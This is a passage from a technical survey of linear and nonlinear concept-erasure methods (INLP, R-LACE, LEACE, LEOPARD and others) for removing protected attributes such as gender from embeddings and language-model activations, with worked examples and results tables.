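To use INLP in a working classifier, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a neural network on the task, then applied INLP to its last hidden layer and retrained only the final linear layer. They measured bias by the TPR gap, as in the earlier experiments on biographies.

The first task was to predict the sentiment of tweets. The researchers varied how strongly sentiment was linked to dialect, which they used as a proxy for race. In the most skewed version, 80% of the happy tweets were in African American English and 80% of the sad ones were in Standard American English.

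| Share of happy tweets in African American English | Accuracy, before → after INLP | TPR gap, before → after INLP |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 76% → 75% | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| 60% | 78% → 74% | 0.29 → 0.22 |
| 70% | 81% → 66% | 0.38 → 0.24 |
| 80% | 84% → 67% | 0.45 → 0.15 |

INLP reduced the gap most where it had been largest, but accuracy there fell by 17 percentage points, to 67%. A fair classifier should lose some accuracy here, because the original used dialect as a clue. That is presumably why the original's accuracy rose from 76% to 84% as the data became more skewed. But 67% is well below the 76% it achieved when dialect didn't help, so INLP probably removed information about sentiment too. Fewer rounds would have been a better compromise, since in the most skewed version the first 180 greatly reduced the gap with little loss of accuracy.

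The second task was to predict people's professions from the *Bias in Bios* biographies. The researchers represented each biography as a bag of words (which words it contains), as a sum of FastText vectors, and as a vector from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They ran INLP for 100, 150 and 300 rounds respectively. The gap in the table is the root mean square over the 28 professions, so it can't be compared with the averages Prost and colleagues reported.

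| Representation | Accuracy, before → after | TPR gap, before → after | Correlation of gap with share of women, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 78.2% → 80.1% | 0.203 → 0.124 | 0.894 → 0.670 |
| FastText | 78.1% → 73.0% | 0.184 → 0.089 | 0.896 → 0.425 |
| BERT | 80.9% → 75.2% | 0.184 → 0.095 | 0.883 → 0.470 |

For FastText and BERT, the gap fell by about half and accuracy fell by five to six points. The correlation with the share of women was also much lower after INLP than after deleting names and pronouns, even though INLP left every "she" in the text. This is good evidence that the classifiers had been using the information INLP removed, but the remaining gaps show that removing it did not make them fair.

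In both tasks, each round's classifier saw only examples with the same task label, such as biographies of nurses. Ravfogel and colleagues did this because gender might be impossible to predict in the data as a whole but still predictable among nurses. Parikh and colleagues later found another reason to work within one class at a time. Suppose 30% of one group and 10% of another have a disease. If the vectors have the same distribution in both groups, any classifier that uses them must diagnose the disease equally often in both. If it diagnoses 20% of each group, it will be wrong about at least 10% of each. In general, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their rates of disease, which here is 20 percentage points.

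Parikh and colleagues compared the two aims on Dutch census data, after enlarging the difference between the groups. When they made the vectors nearly independent of group, the task score fell from 0.90 to 0.71, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5, and the gap in error rates between the groups rose from 0.05 to 0.31. When they matched the groups only among people with the same outcome, the score was 0.89 and the gap was 0.03. Trying to erase a protected attribute completely can therefore make a classifier both less accurate and less fair.

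### Damage to unrelated information

INLP assumes that a classifier trained to predict gender will use only gender. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this assumption can fail even under ideal conditions. Suppose that a network represents four people with one coordinate for gender and one for profession:

| Person | Original (gender, profession) | After one round of INLP |
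|---|---|---|
| Male surgeon | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Female nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Male nurse | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Female surgeon | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

The first coordinate alone identifies gender perfectly, but a support vector machine maximizes the gap between the classes. A boundary based only on the first coordinate is at a distance of 1 from the nearest points. A boundary that weights both coordinates equally is √2, or about 1.41, from all four points. Training therefore produces w = (1, 1), and INLP deletes that direction.

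After the deletion, the male surgeon and the female nurse have the same coordinates, so no classifier can tell their professions apart. For the other two people, the profession coordinate is now the negative of the gender coordinate. A classifier that used only the profession coordinate, and so ignored gender, now depends on gender even without retraining. Another round of INLP would leave all four people at (0, 0).

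The proof applies whenever gender is perfectly predictable from its own features and the task features also separate the men from the women among the examples nearest the boundary. Kumar, Tan and Sharma proved a similar result for adversarial removal. They also tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the unwanted concept, so INLP should have left them unchanged. One classifier detected whether one sentence contradicts another, and the unwanted concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Its accuracy fell to chance whenever negation was correlated with the right answer. On two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60%.

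Stopping INLP early may not help. In an artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words and the unwanted concept was sentence length. The original classifier ignored length, but by the time INLP began to reduce accuracy, changing a sentence's length shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

These tests were harsher than INLP's intended use in one respect, because the main experiments kept the task classifier frozen, while Ravfogel and colleagues retrained its last layer. Training each INLP round within a single task class also removes the correlation that causes the problem, and Kumar, Tan and Sharma used the same method to get clean classifiers for comparison. But this isn't possible for word embeddings, which have no task labels. If most words about sport are male-biased, a gender classifier will learn to recognise sport, and INLP will delete some of what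 distinguishes sport from other subjects.

Ravfogel and colleagues found little sign of such damage in ordinary words, whose nearest neighbours mostly stayed the same. First names changed more. Before INLP, the nearest words to "Robert" were "Richard", "William" and "James". Afterwards, the nearest was "Pattinson", the surname of the actor Robert Pattinson. On SimLex-999, a standard test of word similarity, the vectors' correlation with human judgements rose from 0.373 to 0.489, even though INLP can only remove information. They suggested that gender had been distorting the similarities.

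In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found instead that INLP's better SimLex and WEAT scores came from deleting many directions, and that it hardly mattered which ones. They repeated the experiment with a single projection, along the difference between the average male vector and the average female one. This stopped linear classifiers from recovering gender about as well as INLP did, but the SimLex score stayed at 0.373. Deleting random directions as well improved the SimLex score as INLP had, and also reproduced INLP's advantage on the WEAT tests.

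The side effects can be severe in a language model. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, used INLP to remove grammatical information from BERT and test whether the model relies on it to predict words. Removing the grammatical relations between words took 779 projections and reduced word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 8.7%. But 779 random projections reduced it even further, to 4.7%, so the drop was not evidence that BERT used those relations. Removing a coarser property, word classes such as noun and verb, took 240 projections and reduced accuracy to 73.0%, while 240 random projections reduced it only to 90.2%. This difference is better evidence that BERT used the property.

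### The number of rounds

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) proved in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of rounds INLP needs can't show that gender occupies many dimensions. Ravfogel and colleagues had inferred from INLP's many rounds that the gender subspace is "spanned by dozens to hundreds of orthogonal directions".

The earlier example of a gender score s and an unrelated property n shows that the number of rounds INLP needs depends on how the embedding stores the same information. If it stores each word as (s, n), the first classifier uses only the first coordinate and one round removes gender completely, but if it stores each word as (s + n, n), INLP needs two rounds. Both versions contain exactly the same information, because adding or subtracting the second coordinate converts one into the other. In both, a single well-chosen deletion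 is enough to remove gender.

Jin and colleagues proved this for normally distributed s and n, classifiers fitted by least squares, and any nonzero amount of mixing between the coordinates. In another construction, erasing a concept that needed only two dimensions took two rounds in some coordinates and eight, the number of dimensions in the whole space, in others. Rotating the space doesn't change the number of rounds, but stretching or skewing it can. The effect also appeared in simulations with 4,000 examples and a more practical stopping rule. Erasure stopped after one round in all 20 runs with the original coordinates. With strongly mixed coordinates, it took at least two rounds in all 20 runs and nearly six on average.

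The proof doesn't cover the support vector machines that Ravfogel and colleagues used, and Jin and colleagues did not test word embeddings. The proof also doesn't contradict INLP's other results, since linear classifiers did fail on the edited vectors. But Haghighatkhah and colleagues had already found the same discrepancy in GloVe, where INLP needed 10 to 15 rounds to stop linear classifiers from recovering gender and their method needed one projection. INLP needed many deletions because of how it chooses directions, and a better choice could avoid most of the damage.

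## 2022 to 2023: exact linear erasure and LEACE

INLP can need dozens of rounds before linear classifiers stop recovering gender, but in 2022 two teams found that deleting one well-chosen direction from word vectors had the same effect. In 2023 a third team proved which direction must be removed and derived LEACE, the smallest edit that removes it.

### A game between a classifier and a projection

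Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treated erasure as a game with two players. One picks a linear classifier with weights θ and tries to keep its errors low. The other picks a projection P that deletes k directions from every vector, and tries to make the errors high:

min over θ, max over P of Σ loss(y, θ·Px)

The sum runs over all words, and y is the gender label of the word with vector x. INLP does only the first player's part, because it never searches for the deletion that would make the next classifier perform worst.

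For least-squares regression the game has an exact solution, which is to delete the direction given by the covariance between the vectors and the labels. For ordinary classifiers the team had to search for a solution. A projection either keeps a direction or deletes it, so it is hard to improve in small steps. Their method, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), therefore allows partial deletions during the search. It adjusts the classifier to lower the loss, adjusts P to raise it, moves P back to the nearest permitted matrix, and repeats.

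On the GloVe words from the INLP study, deleting a single direction with R-LACE lowered the accuracy of a linear support vector machine from 100% to almost 50%. INLP had not reached that level after deleting 20 directions. R-LACE also lowered the WEAT effect size for careers and family from 1.69 to 0.78. One round of INLP lowered it to 1.15, and deleting the main direction of the ten gendered pairs from 2016 left it at 1.69. Because R-LACE deleted only one direction, its improvement can't come from the number of deletions, the way INLP's did.

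The team next used BERT vectors of the *Bias in Bios* biographies and retrained the profession classifier after each edit. "Fine-tuned" BERT had also been trained on the profession task. The TPR gap is the root mean square over 28 professions. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5% of the time.

| Vectors | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.3% | 79.1% | 0.145 |
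| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5% | 78.9% | 0.109 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0% | 79.1% | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2% | 71.9% | 0.099 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 96.9% | 85.1% | 0.123 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, R-LACE, 1 direction | 54.6% | 85.1% | 0.117 |

R-LACE matched the erasure that INLP achieved with 100 directions, making gender barely predictable where it had been almost perfectly predictable, while hardly reducing accuracy. But the gap in true positive rate (TPR) between men and women fell by only a quarter, and in the fine-tuned model it fell by 0.006, which was less than the variation between training runs. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that the connection between predicting gender and the TPR gap "is not clear cut".

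### The difference between two averages

Haghighatkhah and colleagues used a single deletion called mean projection, which needs no search because its direction is the difference between the two groups' averages. They explained that this works better than deleting a classifier's direction because the averages depend on every word. A support vector machine places its boundary according to the few words nearest to it, so deleting its direction can leave most of the two groups separated.

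Mean projection also disturbed other words less than INLP did. Of 120 nearest neighbours in GloVe, three for each of 40 randomly chosen words, mean projection replaced 8 and INLP replaced 43.

The method's weakness is that a few extreme words can pull a group's average away from most of the group. The team proposed a more robust alternative based on a multidimensional version of the median, but it takes too much computation for vectors with hundreds of entries.

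### When linear erasure is exact

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out in *LEACE* exactly what a linear edit has to achieve. A linear predictor gives each vector x a score b + a·x, and a loss function L measures how bad that score is, given the true label. They considered convex losses, for which the loss at the average of several scores is never more than the average of their losses. Logistic regression, least squares and support vector machines all learn by minimising a loss of this kind.

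Vectors are linearly guarded if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor does better than the best constant score. Belrose and colleagues proved that three conditions are equivalent:

1. The vectors are linearly guarded.
2. Every class has the same mean vector.
3. Every coordinate of the vectors has zero covariance with the class label.

The step from the second condition to the first uses Jensen's inequality, which is the property of convex functions just described. Take any linear predictor and look at one class z with mean μ_z. The average score in that class is b + a·μ_z, so

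average of L(b + a·x, z) over the class ≥ L(b + a·μ_z, z)

If all the classes have the same mean μ, the right-hand side is the loss from giving every vector the same score, b + a·μ. Averaging over the classes shows that the predictor does no better than this constant, and therefore no better than the best constant.

The converse is also easy to show for logistic regression with two equally common classes. A classifier that ignores the vectors has *a* = 0, where the gradient of the loss with respect to *a* is −(μ₁ − μ₀)/4. If the two means differ, moving *a* slightly towards μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the classifier can do better by using the vectors than by ignoring them.

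The third condition is a restatement of the second, because the covariance between coordinate i and membership of class j is

P(class j) × (mean of coordinate i in class j − overall mean of coordinate i)

The covariance condition is the most useful of the three for designing an edit. If Σ_xz is the table of these covariances, replacing every x by Px + c changes the table to PΣ_xz, so the edited vectors are linearly guarded exactly when P maps every column of Σ_xz to zero. With two classes, every column is a multiple of the difference in means, μ₁ − μ₀. EleutherAI, the research group that led the work, wrote in a blog post that deleting this direction is "both necessary and sufficient". With k classes, there are at most k − 1 directions to delete.

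Mean projection therefore achieves exact linear guardedness, although its inventors had shown this only by experiment. The theorem also partly explains what went wrong in 2016. The difference between "he" and "she" is not the same as the difference between the average male-biased word and the average female-biased word, so removing the he-she direction left the two averages different.

The guarantee is about loss, and a low loss isn't quite the same as high accuracy. Suppose the vectors have one coordinate, which takes the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 in one class and −1, −1, −1 and 3 in the other. Both means are 0, so the vectors are linearly guarded and logistic regression learns nothing from them, but the rule "positive means the first class" is still right for six of the eight. Haghighatkhah and colleagues had noticed the same problem with outliers. For a related reason, Ravfogel, Goldberg and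 Cotterell had proposed separate definitions of guardedness for loss and accuracy in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022). In the experiments on GloVe and BERT, accuracy did fall to about chance, so real vectors seem less prone to this problem than the example. The means are also estimated from a sample, so erasure that is exact on that sample will be only approximate on new words or biographies.

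### The smallest edit

Many matrices satisfy PΣ_xz = 0, including the one that turns every vector into zero. Belrose and colleagues looked for the one that changes the vectors least, as measured by the average squared distance between each vector and its edited version. The answer is least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE:

r(x) = x − W⁻¹ΠW(x − μ)

Here μ is the overall mean, and W is a matrix that whitens the data, which makes the vectors' coordinates uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. If the data don't vary in some direction, the formula uses a generalised inverse. Π is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of WΣ_xz. The formula therefore whitens a vector, finds the part that lies along the whitened differences in means, converts that part back to the original space, and subtracts it.

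For example, let men and women be equally common, with means (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Within each group the first coordinate has variance 4, the second has variance 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The overall mean is (0, 0), and the overall covariance adds the spread between the groups to the spread within them:

Σ = [[4, 0], [0, 1]] + [[1, 1], [1, 1]] = [[5, 1], [1, 2]]

Any exact erasure must delete the direction d = (1, 1). The choice that remains is how much of d to subtract from each vector. Mean projection subtracts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ times d. For a single direction, the LEACE formula subtracts

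(dᵀΣ⁻¹x) / (dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

times d. The inverse of Σ is [[2, −1], [−1, 5]]/9, so dᵀΣ⁻¹ = (1/9, 4/9) and dᵀΣ⁻¹d = 5/9. The amount is therefore 0.2x₁ + 0.8x₂, and the complete edit is multiplication by

P = [[0.8, −0.8], [−0.2, 0.2]]

This sends both (1, 1) and (−1, −1) to (0, 0), as it should.

The mean squared change is the squared length of d, which is 2, times the variance of the amount subtracted. For LEACE that variance is 0.04 × 5 + 0.64 × 2 + 2 × 0.16 × 1 = 1.8, so the change is 3.6. For mean projection it is 2.25, so the change is 4.5. LEACE does better because the second coordinate varies less within each group and so better indicates how much of a vector's position comes from gender.

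For example, whitening moves the point (3, 1) to about (1.29, 0.46) and d = (1, 1) to about (0.37, 0.65). The projection of the whitened point onto the whitened d is 1.4 times the whitened d. Unwhitening turns this projection into 1.4 × (1, 1), and subtracting that from (3, 1) leaves (1.6, −0.4). Mean projection would have left (1, −1).

An orthogonal projection measures and subtracts along the same direction. LEACE is an oblique projection because, in this example, it measures with weights proportional to (1, 4) but subtracts along (1, 1). INLP with a least-squares classifier would instead delete the direction (1, 4), which would leave the two means different and require a second round.

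An even smaller edit is possible if each person's gender is known at the time of editing. Subtracting each group's own mean makes the groups' means equal, with a mean squared change of 2. Belrose and colleagues called this method Oracle LEACE, but a system that screens new biographies would rarely have the gender labels that the method needs.

### Biographies before and after refitting

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on the biographies with vectors from BERT. After erasure, logistic regression could predict gender no better than chance. R-LACE came close to this but took about a hundred times as long. They also measured the effect on profession prediction.

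| Vectors and classifier | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original vectors | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After LEACE | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After LEACE, classifier refitted | 78.1% | 0.158 |

In the second row, the gap fell by more than half and accuracy fell by two points. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. These results apparently come from a classifier trained before the erasure, since the paper then gives results for a refitted one. Refitting recovered less than a point of accuracy and reversed about two-thirds of the reduction in the gap.

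No linear classifier can predict gender from the erased vectors. Yet a new linear classifier refitted on the same vectors, biographies and professions was much more biased than the old one. The R-LACE results above also came from retrained classifiers, which may be why that gap fell by only a quarter.

One explanation is that LEACE makes the average representations of men and women equal only over the whole dataset, so gender can still be predictable within a profession, as the INLP team had warned. The overall averages can match even if female nurses lie to one side of male nurses, as long as female surgeons lie to the other side of male surgeons, and a refitted classifier can use these differences. When Haghighatkhah and colleagues applied mean projection separately within each of the 28 professions, the gap for BERT fell by about half, to 0.083. That fits the explanation, although the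 experiments also differ in other ways.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell pointed to a second route. A profession classifier computes a linear score for each profession, and linear guardedness ensures that each score has the same average for men and women. But the classifier then picks the profession with the highest score, and that step isn't linear. For example, suppose the men's vectors are (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and the women's are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have the same mean, so the vectors are linearly guarded. A classifier with four labels can still assign a different label to each quadrant, and each label then reveals the gender.

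This can happen with more than two labels but not with two, at least under the simplifying assumptions of their proof. Using BERT vectors from which R-LACE had erased gender, they trained classifiers with four to eight labels to leak it, and the predicted labels revealed gender almost perfectly. Because the classifiers were trained to leak gender, the experiment shows how much can leak, not how much a normal profession classifier leaks.

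Refitting the classifier also removes most of LEACE's advantage over cruder methods. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions after either one. In the worked case, LEACE turns a vector into (x₁ − x₂) × (0.8, −0.2) and mean projection turns it into (x₁ − x₂) × (0.5, −0.5). Both keep only x₁ − x₂, which a refitted classifier can rescale by any factor.

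The smaller edit matters when the rest of the model is unchanged. Holstege and colleagues tested this by editing the last layer of Meta's Llama language models without retraining them. The models completed sentences that began with a profession, such as "the plumber wanted that". Each profession had two scores, one for how male it is by stereotype (high for "plumber") and one for how male it is by definition (high for "waiter", low for "waitress"). The researchers erased the stereotype score, then estimated the factor by which a one-unit increase in each score multiplied the odds of "he" over "she", where a factor of 1 would mean no influence.

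| Model | Edit | Stereotype | Definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| | Orthogonal projection | 0.80 | 5.90 |
| | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| | Orthogonal projection | 0.87 | 3.50 |
| | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |

Both edits removed the stereotype's influence and slightly overcorrected. LEACE preserved about twice as much of the legitimate influence, but still lost more than half of it in Llama 3. The paper's own method, SPLICE, also requires the covariance with a chosen second property to stay the same. SPLICE kept the factor at 13.43 in Llama 3 but raised it to 24.27 in Llama 2, well above the original, so it protects the second property but can change its influence.

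### Erasure as a test of use

A probe can't show whether a model uses a property, so *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for use by erasing the property from BERT's vectors. The team then ran the rest of the model on the edited vectors and measured how much worse it became at predicting words. They found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how important the property was for the task.

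The original test used INLP. Belrose and colleagues repeated it for word classes such as noun and verb, editing one layer of BERT at a time. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still identify word classes better than chance. LEACE erased the word-class information by removing 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes.

INLP damaged word prediction most at layer 6, while LEACE hardly affected it until layer 8 and damaged it most at layer 11. Because INLP removed hundreds of dimensions, there is no good way to tell how much of its effect at layer 6 came from removing information about word classes.

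Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated their INLP tests with LEACE. The table gives BERT's accuracy at predicting words, with the number of directions removed in brackets. Accuracy was 94.1% before any edit.

| Property removed | INLP | LEACE | As many random directions as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (779) | 86.8% (41) | 93.7% |
| Detailed word classes | 14.6% (765) | 71.0% (45) | 94.0% |
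| Broad word classes | 73.0% (240) | 90.2% (12) | 94.0% |

Removing grammatical relations with LEACE lowers accuracy by only about seven points, but the same number of random deletions barely lowers it at all, so this smaller drop is much better evidence that BERT uses the property. The researchers also gave the edited models the correct labels for the property they had removed. Restoring grammatical relations this way brought accuracy back to 96.6% after LEACE but only to 87.1% after INLP, which suggests that INLP had also destroyed other information.

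### Concept scrubbing

If only one layer is edited, a later layer may recompute the property from the information that remains. Belrose and colleagues therefore applied LEACE to the input of every layer, a procedure they called concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the vectors that reach the next, so they worked from the first layer to the last, fitting LEACE at each one to the vectors produced after all the earlier edits.

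They scrubbed word classes from two families of language models, Meta's LLaMA and EleutherAI's Pythia, and measured how well the models then predicted text. The results are in bits per byte, where lower is better. The last column shows a baseline that uses only how common each word or word fragment is.

| Model | No edit | Random directions | LEACE | Orthogonal projection | Frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
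| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the models rely heavily on word classes. They added that an experiment with the orthogonal projection alone would have overestimated this reliance. LEACE may overestimate it too. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than the baseline that ignores context, and losing only the information about which words are nouns should not make a model that bad. Small side effects of the erasure probably accumulate from layer to layer.

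LEACE uses an oblique projection, which can lengthen a vector, whereas an orthogonal projection never does. In the worked case, LEACE moves (1, −1) to (1.6, −0.4), which is 17% longer. Repeated over many layers, this lengthening made the numbers in some models grow until the output was no longer valid. The fix was to blend LEACE with the orthogonal projection whenever the total variance would otherwise have increased. The blend is still exact, because any weighted average of two matrices that turn Σ_xz into zero also turns it into zero.

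They did not scrub gender, or any concept as narrow as a social stereotype. They suggested that developers might one day build scrubbing into training so that models never use a protected attribute, but they didn't know whether a model would bypass the constraint by learning to encode the attribute nonlinearly.

### Activation steering

Developers now use the same mathematics to control what language models say. In activation steering, they change a model's internal vectors while it generates text. The usual steering vector s is the difference between the average vector when a concept is present and the average when it is absent. Adding multiples of s strengthens the concept. To suppress it, for example to make a model less toxic, they scale s to length 1 and replace each internal vector h by

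h − (h·s)s

This is mean projection. It is also the first step of hard debiasing in 2016, except for how the direction is chosen. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved in *MidSteer* that mean projection is a special case of LEACE. The two coincide when the vectors have a mean of zero and are already white, meaning they vary equally in all directions.

The internal vectors of real models rarely meet these conditions. Deleting s still gives exact linear guardedness, but it changes the vectors more than necessary. In the worked case, the change was 4.5 instead of 3.6. With either method, the guarantee covers only linear predictors, and the later layers that process the edited vectors are not linear.

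## 2022 to 2026: what survives linear erasure

LEACE ensures that no linear predictor of a concept does better than a constant guess, but a nonlinear predictor can still recover the concept completely from vectors that meet that condition. In the earlier four-point pattern, class one is at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class zero is at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have the mean (0, 0), so LEACE leaves every point unchanged, and the product of the two coordinates still gives the class.

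A very small neural network can learn this rule. Its hidden units typically compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the inputs, and max(0, z) + max(0, −z) = |z|. Four hidden units are therefore enough for

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|

which is 2 for class one and −2 for class zero. Real vectors can behave similarly. After INLP had defeated every linear classifier on GloVe, a network with one hidden layer still identified the gender of 85% of the words.

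### Erasure in kernel space

A kernel can in effect add the product x₁x₂ as an extra coordinate, so a linear eraser working in that larger space could delete the pattern. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* tried this on GloVe vectors. The method runs R-LACE's game between a classifier and a projection, but in the larger space. It then trains a neural network to produce ordinary word vectors whose enlarged versions match the erased ones.

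Before erasure, classifiers identified gender with over 99% accuracy whichever kernel they used. Afterwards, the accuracy of a classifier that used the same kernel and settings fell to 59% for a polynomial kernel, 69% for the RBF kernel and 75% for the Laplace kernel. These are averages over several settings, and some settings worked much better than others.

The protection did not carry over to other classifiers. After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a polynomial classifier with different settings predicted gender with 98% accuracy, and an RBF classifier with 96%. A network with one hidden layer reached 97% whichever kernel the team had used for the erasure, and mixing several kernels did not help. Every version of the erasure lowered the effect size on the WEAT test for science and the arts from 1.56 to about 0.74, so anyone relying on that test would have seen a large improvement even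 though the vectors still encoded gender almost perfectly.

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) explain why in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*. Linear erasure inside a kernel's space stops only predictors that are linear in that space. Two classes can have the same mean there and still differ in other ways, as the four points do in two dimensions. Akbari and colleagues therefore reverse the order, editing the vectors first and then using a kernel to check whether the edited vectors still depend on the concept.

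### LEOPARD

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, also apply the kernel after the edit. Their method, LEOPARD, looks for an orthogonal projection that makes the whole distribution of vectors the same for each group, where LEACE matches only the means. It measures the difference between two groups by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average k within group 1 + average k within group 2 − 2 × average k between the groups

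Here k is the RBF kernel, exp(−|x − y|²/2σ²), which measures how similar x and y are. If the groups have the same distribution, pairs from different groups are on average as similar as pairs from the same group, so the total is zero. With this kernel, the total is zero only if the distributions are the same.

In the four-point example with σ² = 2, the average k is 0.568 within each class and 0.368 between them, so MMD² is 1.136 − 0.736 = 0.40. If we keep only the first coordinate, each class consists of the values 1 and −1, so the average k is 0.684 both within and between classes, and MMD² is zero. A linear edit can therefore remove nonlinear information if we use a nonlinear measure to choose what to delete.

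Users of LEOPARD choose how many dimensions to keep. The method worked better when Saillenfest and Lemberger first deleted the difference in means, because matching distributions only approximately can leave a strong linear signal. The table shows results for this two-step version on BERT vectors of the *Bias in Bios* biographies, with small neural networks as the classifiers. The baseline for gender is again 53.5%.

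| Dimensions kept | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy | TPR gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 | 99.4% | 80.0% | 0.156 |
| 250 | – | 70.1% | 0.106 |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% | – |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% | 0.082 |

Gender accuracy came close to chance when 150 dimensions were left, but reaching that point required deleting 618 dimensions, compared with one for LEACE, and lowered profession accuracy by more than 14 points. Two earlier nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, did worse, with profession accuracies of 55.6% and 51.4%. Even with only 50 dimensions left, half of the original gap in true positive rates remained.

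On GloVe, keeping 125 of the 300 dimensions reduced the accuracy of predicting gender from 100% to 51.8%. The vectors' correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.70 to 0.64. On tweets, LEOPARD reduced the accuracy of predicting race, labelled by dialect, from 88.0% to 57.2%, but sentiment accuracy fell by more than five points. FaRM reduced race accuracy further on the tweets and lost less sentiment accuracy.

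The method also needs a lot of memory, because MMD compares every pair of vectors in a batch. The batches of 8,192 vectors used for gender involve about 67 million distances each, although batches of 512 often gave competitive results. The tests on the edited vectors used only one family of neural networks, and given the kernel results, that family's failure is limited evidence that others would fail too.

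### Can nonlinear erasure be exact?

In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no tractable method can prevent every nonlinear predictor from recovering a concept without damaging other information, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. They suspected that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. In the worst case, the vectors could contain the concept in encrypted form, and nobody could find it in a reasonable time without the key.

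This worst-case argument gives reason to doubt that anyone will find a general erasure method with a guarantee for all data. It does not show that ordinary embeddings resist erasure, since nobody expects word2vec embeddings to store gender in encrypted form.

Later theory uses the exception for known data. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a function that erases a concept perfectly, but only if the vectors take finitely many values and their full distribution is known. According to the paper, this distribution may be hard to estimate when data are scarce.

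*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses two neural networks. An encoder turns each vector x into a vector z, and a decoder rebuilds x from z and the concept label c. Training penalises errors in the rebuilt vector and any statistical dependence between z and c. In the four-point example, the encoder could output z = x₁. The decoder could then compute x₂ = cz, where c is 1 for class one and −1 for class zero. Since z is independent of the class, and z and c together determine x, this encoder removes only the class.

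Simai and colleagues proved that perfect independence and perfect reconstruction are together sufficient for ideal erasure, though actual training only approximates both. On the BERT biographies, their method reduced gender accuracy to about 56% while keeping profession accuracy at about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, kept profession accuracy at 56% without using profession labels and 61% with them. Nonlinear erasure therefore loses considerably less useful information than it used to.

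The proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the data. This is false for these biographies, where occupation alone predicts gender correctly about 63% of the time. To lower gender accuracy to 56%, an eraser probably has to hide some of what occupation reveals about gender.

### Tasks associated with the erased attribute

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this problem with a hospital that shares embeddings of chest X-rays. Recipients may use them to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, but the hospital wants to hide whether the patient has a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. Most patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, so the diagnosis alone is a good clue. The paper calls guessing from the diagnosis "imputation". Conditional leakage is whatever else the embeddings reveal about the tube, such as which of two patients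 with the same diagnosis has one.

They proved that an eraser cannot prevent both kinds of linear prediction and leave a linear detector working. Take any linear score for pneumothorax, and suppose it has no conditional leakage on average. Its mean is then g₁ for images with a pneumothorax and g₀ for images without one, whether or not there is a tube. Let π₁ be the share of patients with a tube who have a pneumothorax, and π₀ the share among patients without a tube. The mean scores of these two groups of patients differ by

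(π₁ − π₀)(g₁ − g₀)

LEACE makes this difference zero, because linear guardedness over the whole population requires equal means. If π₁ and π₀ differ, g₁ must equal g₀, so the average score does not depend on the diagnosis. A score that still predicts the diagnosis must therefore have some conditional leakage.

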